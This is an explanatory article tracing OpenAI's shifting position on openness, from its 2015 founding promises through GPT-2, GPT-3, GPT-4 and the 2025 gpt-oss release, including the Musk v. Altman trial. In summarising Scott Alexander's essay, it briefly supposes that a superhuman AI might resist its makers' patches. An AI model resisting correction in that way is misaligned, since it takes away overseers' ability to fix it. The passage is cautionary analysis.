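# OpenAI's changing position on openness, from its founding in 2015 to the gpt-oss release

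## What did OpenAI promise about openness in 2015, and what did its founders say in private?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit artificial intelligence laboratory in California. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX. The founders promised to spread the laboratory's work widely, but from 2019 OpenAI withheld more and more of it. In August 2025 it changed course again and released two language models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Musk has called the years in between a betrayal, while OpenAI maintains that its mission never changed. Who is right depends partly on what the founders promised and partly on what "open" means.

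People use the word "openness" for at least three practices. The first is publishing research, meaning papers and often code, so that others can learn the method. OpenAI did this from the start. Its tax return for 2016, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises, lists nearly half a dozen research papers. The second is releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking permission. The third is keeping the weights and letting people use the model through the developer's servers, often by way of an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to the model. The developer can then monitor use and cut users off. OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 this way in 2020, while also giving Microsoft a copy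 to use in Microsoft products.

The term "open source" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means releasing everything others need to study, change and rebuild a system, but many people use it for releasing the weights alone. In 2015 OpenAI's founders used it even more loosely, to mean giving away whatever they made.

### The public promise

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 in *Introducing OpenAI*, a post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director (OpenAI, 2015). The post said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents it had with the world. Only the patent pledge was a firm commitment, since researchers could choose not to publish. The post did not mention releasing trained models. Its larger aim was that AI should be "as broadly and evenly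 distributed as possible", which a company could try to achieve by publishing research, sharing patents or releasing models.

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before its public announcement. A copy is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's attorney general. Under its purpose clause, OpenAI would "seek to open source technology" for the public's benefit "when applicable". Both "seek to" and "when applicable" weaken the commitment, and the certificate does not define when open-sourcing applies or who decides.

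OpenAI made firmer commitments in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI called regularly sharing research with the public "central to the mission". It promised to release software under open-source licences, and wrote that it had no plan to play any role in developing commercial products.

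Some of this language later disappeared. The registration form includes the sentence that OpenAI "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". The software developer Simon Willison, who compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings year by year, found that it dropped the matching sentence in 2018. The certificate changed too. In an amended version, which the open letter Not For Private Gain (2025) dates to April 2020, the corporation seeks to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit, and the words "open source" are gone. (The Verge's list of trial exhibits gives the amended wording under the 2015 date.)

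The founders did not include the qualifier "when applicable" when they spoke to journalists. The technology writer Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman at the launch, and *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the exchange at length. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", rather than only by a company like Google. He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

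They gave safety as the reason. Musk thought having many AIs was probably better than having a small number, especially if each acted as an extension of some person's will. When Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil", Musk conceded that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman compared the situation to ordinary society, where most people are good and together they contain the bad ones. He argued that many AIs would likewise hold the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nothing could counteract a single, far more powerful AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Within a week, Alexander attacked two assumptions behind this argument, that the AIs would be roughly equal in strength and that their owners could control them.

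### The essay and the email

Alexander saw open-sourcing AI as a trade-off. If AI improves slowly and does what its owners want, openness prevents anyone from gaining power by being the only one to have it. But openness also gives everyone the designs, so the most careless developer will be the first to use them fully and will set the pace.

To show why openness might be disastrous, he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and so finishes first if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would all be cautious and would stay ahead in knowledge, but Dr. Good would lose that lead by publishing everything.

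Alexander argued that the danger is greatest in a hard takeoff, a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a very fast rise of AI to far beyond human ability. In his example, an AI makes that rise from the level of a cow within a month. His main evidence was evolution. By his count, it took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with sharp spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Perhaps the hard part of building intelligence comes early, and once researchers have the basic principles, they only need to add simulated neurons. In that case, giving everyone an AI achieves little, because hardly any time passes between the first useful system and one that nobody controls.

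Alexander also questioned the assumption that anyone could control a superhuman AI well enough to "use" it. Programs often do things their makers didn't intend, and the makers patch them, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the patch. He thought the remedy was to test weaker systems for a long time, and that open release would give up the time needed for this. He weighed these risks against the harms OpenAI wanted to prevent, such as monopoly or a rich elite with better AI, and judged that governments could handle most of those harms and that none compared with human extinction.

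Alexander acknowledged that his argument is conditional, writing that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" if progress is gradual. His case for a hard takeoff rests on analogy, and an analogy with hominids does not show how quickly machine learning will improve. He closed by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

The essay reached them on 2 January 2016. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the court exhibits and OpenAI's own releases, has the full exchange with the first sender's name blacked out. According to The Verge, an exhibit at the later trial identified him as Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis had noticed Musk and others giving interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He told Musk that open sourcing was no panacea for safety and was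 "actually very dangerous", said that Alexander's post set out some of the more obvious reasons, and asked for counter-arguments. Hassabis was hardly neutral, since Altman's first email to Musk about the project, in May 2015, had proposed it so that someone other than Google would build advanced AI first.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman at 8:18 that morning, and Sutskever replied at 9:06 in three sentences. In the first, he fairly restates Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous. He adds that this person also has "access to overwhelming amount of hardware". Sutskever thus had a rich and reckless rival in mind, whereas Alexander worried about carelessness in general.

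Sutskever agreed that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He then went well beyond that, writing that "open" means everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once someone has built it, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

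Musk answered at 9:11 with one word, "Yup".

Nobody in the exchange offered Hassabis's counter-arguments or repeated what Altman had told Levy about many AIs holding one another in check. The hard-takeoff argument supports withholding research once a system is close to dangerous. It does not support the view that sharing the science was optional all along, and Sutskever gave no separate argument for that view. His definition of openness replaces publication with a share in the benefits, which a company can provide without publishing anything. Musk's "Yup" came five minutes after a message containing several claims, so it is good evidence that he saw the reservation and raised no objection, but weaker evidence that he had thought it through.

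### Two readings of the exchange

OpenAI made the email public itself, in response to a lawsuit. Musk had sued in February 2024, alleging that the company's closeness to Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology (Fortune, 2024). On 5 March OpenAI (2024) argued in a post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As evidence, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's words and Musk's "Yup", but in the body of the post it ended the quotation just before the parenthesis about recruitment. It also described its openness chiefly as access to its products, above all a free version of ChatGPT with hundreds of millions of users.

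OpenAI maintains that the promise was never unconditional and that Musk knew this. The earlier correspondence supports this. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". In October Altman suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In an email of 20 November 2015, reproduced in a second post by OpenAI (2024) from December of that year, Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Alexander would hope for a similar process a month later. Musk's reply disputed the corporate structure but did not dispute the release rule. It is doubtful that the rule took effect, since the table of contents of the bylaws that OpenAI later filed in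 California has no heading for it.

TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded the opposite in the week of the release, arguing that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic", at odds with what OpenAI told the public. Messages from the drafting of the announcement partly support this. Brockman wrote to Musk in November 2015 that the announcement mostly needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". On 8 December Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In September 2016, eight months after Sutskever had called sharing optional, OpenAI stated in its application to the tax authorities that sharing research was central to its mission.

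In private, the founders also gave reasons for openness besides recruiting, much the same ones they later gave Levy. Altman's June email called the distributed version of the future the one "that seems the safest". In November 2015 Musk suggested naming the laboratory "Freemind" because the name would convey digital intelligence "freely available to all", which he saw as the opposite of DeepMind's approach.

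By the spring of 2016 the founders were also ready to say publicly that OpenAI might not share everything. When a fact-checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, Brockman drafted an answer and sent it to Musk on 21 March. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk replied, "Sounds good". OpenAI expressed a similar reservation in an undated mission statement, probably from 2017 because it mentions a staff of 60. OpenAI would keep nothing private for private benefit, but in the long term it expected to create formal processes for withholding some things.

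So the safety exception soon became public, although Altman left it out when he spoke to Levy. In the draft for *Wired*, Brockman's reason for openness was that giving research away would most benefit the world. In the email to Musk, Sutskever's reason was that it helped with hiring, and a policy adopted for that reason lapses once hiring no longer needs it. The difference would have mattered to any researcher who took a lower salary in 2016 because the laboratory gave its work away.

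### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have led a court to decide what the founding promise meant. He widened the case during 2024, and by November his amended complaint called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in The Verge, 2024). OpenAI called the claims baseless. When the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, the claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Openness was relevant as part of the mission that Musk believed he had funded with $38 million in donations.

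Musk, the first witness, testified that he had helped found OpenAI as a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, which he described as profit-driven and closed-source, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Some of the exhibits complicate his account. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that people from Google feared OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". Brockman planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with others keeping things proprietary and might earn revenue itself one day. According to The Verge, Musk replied by asking who had called.

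Other exhibits date from 2020, when Microsoft obtained its exclusive licence to GPT-3. That September, Musk wrote publicly that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open". Altman defended it in a text message to Musk by appealing to a different kind of openness, saying that OpenAI could still give everyone API access to the model. Musk answered that it was unwise to be, or appear to be, hypocritical, and added, "At least change the name".

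In a 2022 message from the unsealed evidence, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show". The context was commercial, according to the journalist Alex Heath in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, although the message has circulated as a sign that Sutskever regretted the loss of openness. OpenAI's leaders were concerned about Stability AI, which released its models openly, and Sutskever complained that OpenAI was "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, replied that releasing something within weeks merely because Stability was about to do so was not in line with her motivations.

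The jury did not rule on any of this because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours. It was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. The jurors did not reach that question, though a finding on it would have come closest to settling whether the 2015 statements bound anyone.

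Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge had suggested the appeal might be difficult, because the date on which Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Musk maintained that he had recognised the breach only in late 2022, two years after his post calling the GPT-3 licence the opposite of open.

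## Why did OpenAI stop sharing its models and methods?

OpenAI stopped sharing in stages. In 2019 it held back the full version of one language model for nine months. In 2020 it stopped releasing the weights of its leading models, and in 2023 it stopped publishing how it built them. At first it gave safety as the reason, but in 2023 its chief scientist, Sutskever, told journalists that competition mattered more.

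### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of its principles. OpenAI wrote that it currently published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Brockman had drafted a similar reservation for *Wired* two years earlier, and the Charter made it company policy.

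The clause is a forecast. OpenAI did not say how dangerous a result would have to be before it withheld the result, or who would decide, and it did not mention commercial reasons for secrecy. Elsewhere in the Charter, it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first acted on the clause on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, its weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue an opening with paragraphs of coherent prose, though it usually took a few tries to get a good sample.

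OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

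In February OpenAI did not promise to ever release the full model. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, for publishing increasingly large versions while watching for misuse, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revised stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report written mostly by OpenAI staff, gives the sizes and months of the four releases. Synced (2019) gives the exact date of the last.

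| Release | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Larger versions could be misused at scale |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August 2019 | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

(OpenAI had originally given the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

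The finding about misuse came from watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found people there talking about misusing GPT-2, but these people showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by May. The researchers attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement. They also acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, so the finding is mainly about amateurs.

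Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it judged too low for the detector to work alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Accuracy matters because platforms check so much text. A detector that wrongly flagged one human-written post in twenty would flag 50,000 in every million.

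OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because its text seemed only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the earlier version. Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already published.

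### Was the caution justified?

Some researchers, including François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called OpenAI's caution fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement while refusing access to academics. It also objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a proper risk assessment.

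OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger GPT-2 models in February 2019 was probably not just a publicity stunt, though the complaint about it is fair. OpenAI later gave four research institutions access to those models, published findings that both supported and weakened the case for withholding them, and then released the weights.

A more serious objection was that withholding the model would hamper legitimate users more than malicious ones. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, told VentureBeat that it hurt students and academics with few resources and did little to stop anyone malicious from copying the work. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000 and that withholding the model would delay others by a couple of months or more. He was undecided about whether OpenAI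 should have withheld it. He welcomed the delay because it gave people time to prepare, but he thought the most likely serious attacker was a foreign power, which could easily pay for a copy, while many of the people who needed to defend themselves could not.

Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that the best protection against deceptive tools is wide public knowledge of them. In his view, photo editing does limited harm because everybody knows that people fake photographs. He allowed that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive tools, and he asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

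In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students published their weights. OpenAI had delayed public access by about six months, and it is hard to tell whether the delay did any good. The lack of visible misuse is equally consistent with the view that caution worked and the view that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

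### GPT-3 and the API

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper describing its research but did not plan to release the weights. From June 2020, outsiders could use the model only through an API, which was at first a private test for approved customers.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few besides large companies could have used the weights, but smaller companies could use an API. An API also let OpenAI respond to misuse, which it could not do after releasing an open-source model. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam.

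The cost of running GPT-3 is a good reason to offer an API, but it doesn't justify withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have released them as well. Protecting revenue is a better reason to withhold them, because any company with enough computers could have used them to sell a rival service.

The misuse argument is also sound, and later events supported it. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that was studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using two later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI couldn't see them. The episode shows that a developer can catch some attackers if it keeps its weights private, but it doesn't show how much the models had helped them.

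In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products, which gave it more than API access. It presented the deal as a way to democratise AI. OpenAI (2020) announced the same licence without the word "exclusively" and assured API customers that nothing would change for them. The need for money explains why the licence was exclusive. Fear of misuse might justify giving a copy only to a trusted partner, but it does not explain shutting out every other company, however careful.

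OpenAI still released the weights of some other models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It called both state-of-the-art in its comment to the NTIA, where it also praised open weights for letting academics study the internals of models and letting people run models on their own devices. OpenAI therefore did not object to open weights in general. It withheld its flagship language models, which were both the most prone to misuse and the most valuable to sell, so this pattern doesn't show whether safety or commercial interest was the stronger motive.

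### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped sharing its methods as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but omits details of the model's architecture, including its size, and of the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons for the omissions.

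OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it had trained the model on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback. Outsiders had to guess at the rest. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) says the GPT-4 report lacks almost everything needed to understand the architecture. It estimates that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, but this figure depends on assuming a particular design.

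Sutskever explained the secrecy in two interviews that week. *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (Vincent, 2023), an article in The Verge, quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many others wanted to do the same thing. He told Fortune that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would become important as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023).

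Some observers also suspected that OpenAI wanted to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted training data. Sutskever told Vincent that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in that data, and the suspicion has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AGI makes no sense if you believe it will one day be "extremely, unbelievably potent". He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Less than two years later, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025).

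The argument is about AGI, and GPT-4 was not AGI, so it gives a reason to stop sharing at some later point but not in March 2023. Alexander's point that a careful developer needs to keep its lead would justify stopping then, because guarding against competitors would itself serve safety. Neither article reports Sutskever arguing this. He described the secrecy to Vincent as "a maturation of the field".

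He explained his view more fully in a talk at Stanford University, published that April. He said open-sourcing AI is desirable because it prevents power from concentrating in the few companies that build it. He weighed this benefit against "near-term commercial incentives" and a longer-term danger. He asked the audience to imagine an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and collecting the results. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from the talk, he concluded that it would be "obviously irresponsible" to open-source models above some level of capability. He called open-sourcing "a great thing" below that level, and allowed that people could debate where the level was.

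The interviewer then asked whether OpenAI had stopped sharing its work for this reason or because it needed cash from Microsoft. Sutskever answered that capability was "still not that high" and that the field was in a "competitive phase". So by his own rule, safety did not yet require OpenAI to keep its models closed.

Later in the full talk, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), he explained why OpenAI had not remained purely a nonprofit. He said that large neural networks need very expensive data centres and that donors are hard to find because they never get their money back, so OpenAI had taken on investors and capped their returns. He did not say that Microsoft's money was why OpenAI stopped sharing its work, but a company that owes its investors a return has a strong reason not to give away its main product. OpenAI had also listed revenue first when it explained its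 reasons for the API in 2020.

"We were wrong" also fits badly with Sutskever's January 2016 email to Musk, in which he said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. If that was the plan, OpenAI was following it in 2023 and had not made a mistake. The phrase fits Altman's public promise of open-source AI in 2015 much better. Sutskever may have meant that the company's public position had been wrong, but if so, he had privately disagreed with it within a month of the launch. Vincent's readers could not compare the two statements because OpenAI did not publish the email until the following year.

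The reasons had changed too. In both the 2016 email and the Charter, danger was the reason OpenAI would become less open. By 2023 OpenAI had already become less open, but Sutskever said that the danger was still to come.

### Did secrecy make outside safety work harder?

The reaction to the GPT-4 report was mostly hostile. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) collected suggestions that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Emad Mostaque, head of rival Stability AI, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open models.

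Critics also argued that secrecy made AI less safe. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people cannot predict where a model will fail unless they know what went into it. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car and said he would not trust one whose makers had never trained it in snow. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to keep business secrets, but said that when GPT-4 went wrong, outside researchers would have no way to work out a fix.

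Sutskever granted that this had "merit". If more people studied the models, he said, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good". But he said OpenAI already gave certain academic and research institutions access. Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* noted that OpenAI had, for example, let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examine GPT-4 before release for signs that it might seek power. In the technical report, OpenAI also committed to independent auditing and said it planned to share further details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

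This answers only part of the criticism. Researchers with access to a model can test how it behaves, but access alone does not reveal the training data, which Schmidt wanted to know about. OpenAI also chose who received access. When it launched the API in 2020, it had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and started with "a very limited number". Its earlier agreement for GPT-2 research partners required them to submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and to publish only with OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided whether those grounds applied.

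Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, but that people were also right to worry about power becoming centralised. She thought individual companies should not make these decisions, and that independent third parties should help judge whether releasing a particular model makes sense.

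## Why did OpenAI return to open weights in 2025, and what has it done since?

In 2023 Sutskever expected everyone to agree within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but by 31 January 2025 Altman was moving toward openness. When he took questions on Reddit that day, one user asked, as quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?"

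Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it. He wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and said the company needed "a different open source strategy". But he made no promises, adding that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was "not our current highest priority" (full answer in Willison, 2025). The user had asked about research as well as weights, but OpenAI's later change of course mostly concerned weights.

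Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken stock markets with R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Fortune (2025) mentioned R1's reputation for high performance at low cost when it reported Altman's remark.

### From the announcement to the release

On 31 March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model within months, its first since GPT-2. The company planned to consult developers first, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). Fortune called the plan "a pretty big about-face" but noted that OpenAI would still not release its training data.

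Altman postponed the release twice, the second time on 11 July, when it was planned for the following week. He gave no new date. In a post quoted in Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025), he wrote that the company needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI had made the same point about GPT-3 in 2020, but this time it used the point to justify a delay of only some weeks.

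OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, after tests in which its own staff tried to make the models dangerous. It released both at once, whereas it had released GPT-2 in stages.

### What OpenAI released and what it kept

Both models are text-only reasoning models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which many of the parameters are in small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router scores the experts in a layer, picks the four with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The other experts are inactive, so the larger model uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token and needs much less computation than its size suggests.

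| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts to choose from in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Hardware needed | One graphics processor with 80 GB of memory | A computer with 16 GB of memory |

The computer still has to hold all the experts in memory, including the idle ones. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the larger model would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI therefore stored the experts' weights, which make up more than 90% of the total, in a format that uses about four bits per parameter. This lets the larger model fit on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one run on a good laptop.

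In its own tests, OpenAI compared the models with o3-mini and o4-mini, two of the smaller reasoning models it was selling at the time. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, beat o3-mini and matched or beat o4-mini at competitive programming, general problem-solving and using software tools, and it beat o4-mini on health questions and competition mathematics. The smaller gpt-oss-20b matched or beat o3-mini. Neither generally reached the level of o3, OpenAI's larger reasoning model. OpenAI was therefore giving away models about as capable as some it charged for, but less capable than its best.

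The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially. OpenAI added a usage policy but has little power to enforce it. According to its help page, the company does not receive data that people send to copies they run themselves, and it asks the public to report content that breaks the rules. OpenAI does not offer the models through ChatGPT or its API.

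OpenAI did not release the training data or code for gpt-oss, as Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* explained at the launch, so the models are not open source in the strict sense. OpenAI described the later stages of training only in outline. The models learned first from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI said this process was similar to the one it had used for o4-mini, so a full description would have helped competitors copy a commercial product. It did publish the architecture in detail, including the number of experts, although it had refused to disclose even the size of GPT-4.

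### Why did OpenAI release them?

Developers were already using other companies' open models. Erin Yepis, an analyst at the programmers' website Stack Overflow, told Tech Brew (2025) she was surprised that three of the top five language models in a recent survey of developers were open. David Schubmehl of the research firm IDC thought OpenAI's plan reflected competitive pressure from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Google, all of which offered open-weight models.

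An open model could reach such users at little cost to OpenAI's existing business. Brockman told VentureBeat that OpenAI saw the release as "complementary to our other products". Some governments and institutions, for example, cannot let their data leave the country or pass through an outside company's servers, and few of them could have been API customers anyway.

In public OpenAI put more weight on geopolitics. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day of the release, argued that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards that others follow, which makes models "a form of soft power". It also argued that free weights would give undecided countries a reason to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". OpenAI expected a network effect like that of Linux, the free operating system, because each developer's improvements help everyone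 who uses the same model. It quoted its March 2025 submission to the White House, which called the choice between open and closed AI a false one and said that having both "encourages the building of AI on American rails". At the launch, Altman told Fortune (2025) that he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States".

The metaphor of rails fits open weights badly. A railway's owner decides who may run trains on it, but anyone who downloads gpt-oss can retrain it, including a government that wants it to censor information. OpenAI therefore cannot guarantee that an open model will keep its "democratic" values. OpenAI's argument about adoption may still hold, since developers tend to stay with tools they know.

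Encouragement from the US government probably affected how OpenAI presented the release more than the decision itself. When OpenAI released the models in August, it cited the White House's new AI Action Plan, which endorsed open weights, and said its models aligned with US policy priorities. But Altman had announced the release in March, months before the plan was published. OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the plan that same month.

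Competition is the best-supported motive, and it predates DeepSeek. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came out in *Musk v. Altman*. Sutskever's "side show" message, which also reflected worry about Stability AI, dates from the same weeks.

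OpenAI did not release such a model at the time. Altman's 2022 email shows that he had considered open weights as a way to weaken competitors, and he gave no other reason in the quoted passage, but it does not prove what OpenAI's leaders were thinking three years later. A competitive motive also fits the timing of his Reddit answer and the strength of gpt-oss, which could rival other open models but not replace OpenAI's best.

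### OpenAI's open-weight releases since August 2025

OpenAI has released several more open-weight models, all of them specialised or small. It released the first two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on 29 October 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as versions of gpt-oss trained further to sort content. A website's operators write their own rules, for instance on harassment, and the model checks whether a post breaks them. By April 2026, OpenAI's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also included circuit-sparsity, a text model with only 0.4 billion parameters.

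In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that finds and masks names, addresses, account numbers, passwords and other private details in text. It labels text instead of generating it. People can run it on their own machines to remove private details before sending a document elsewhere. OpenAI published it under the Apache 2.0 licence and uses a version of it internally.

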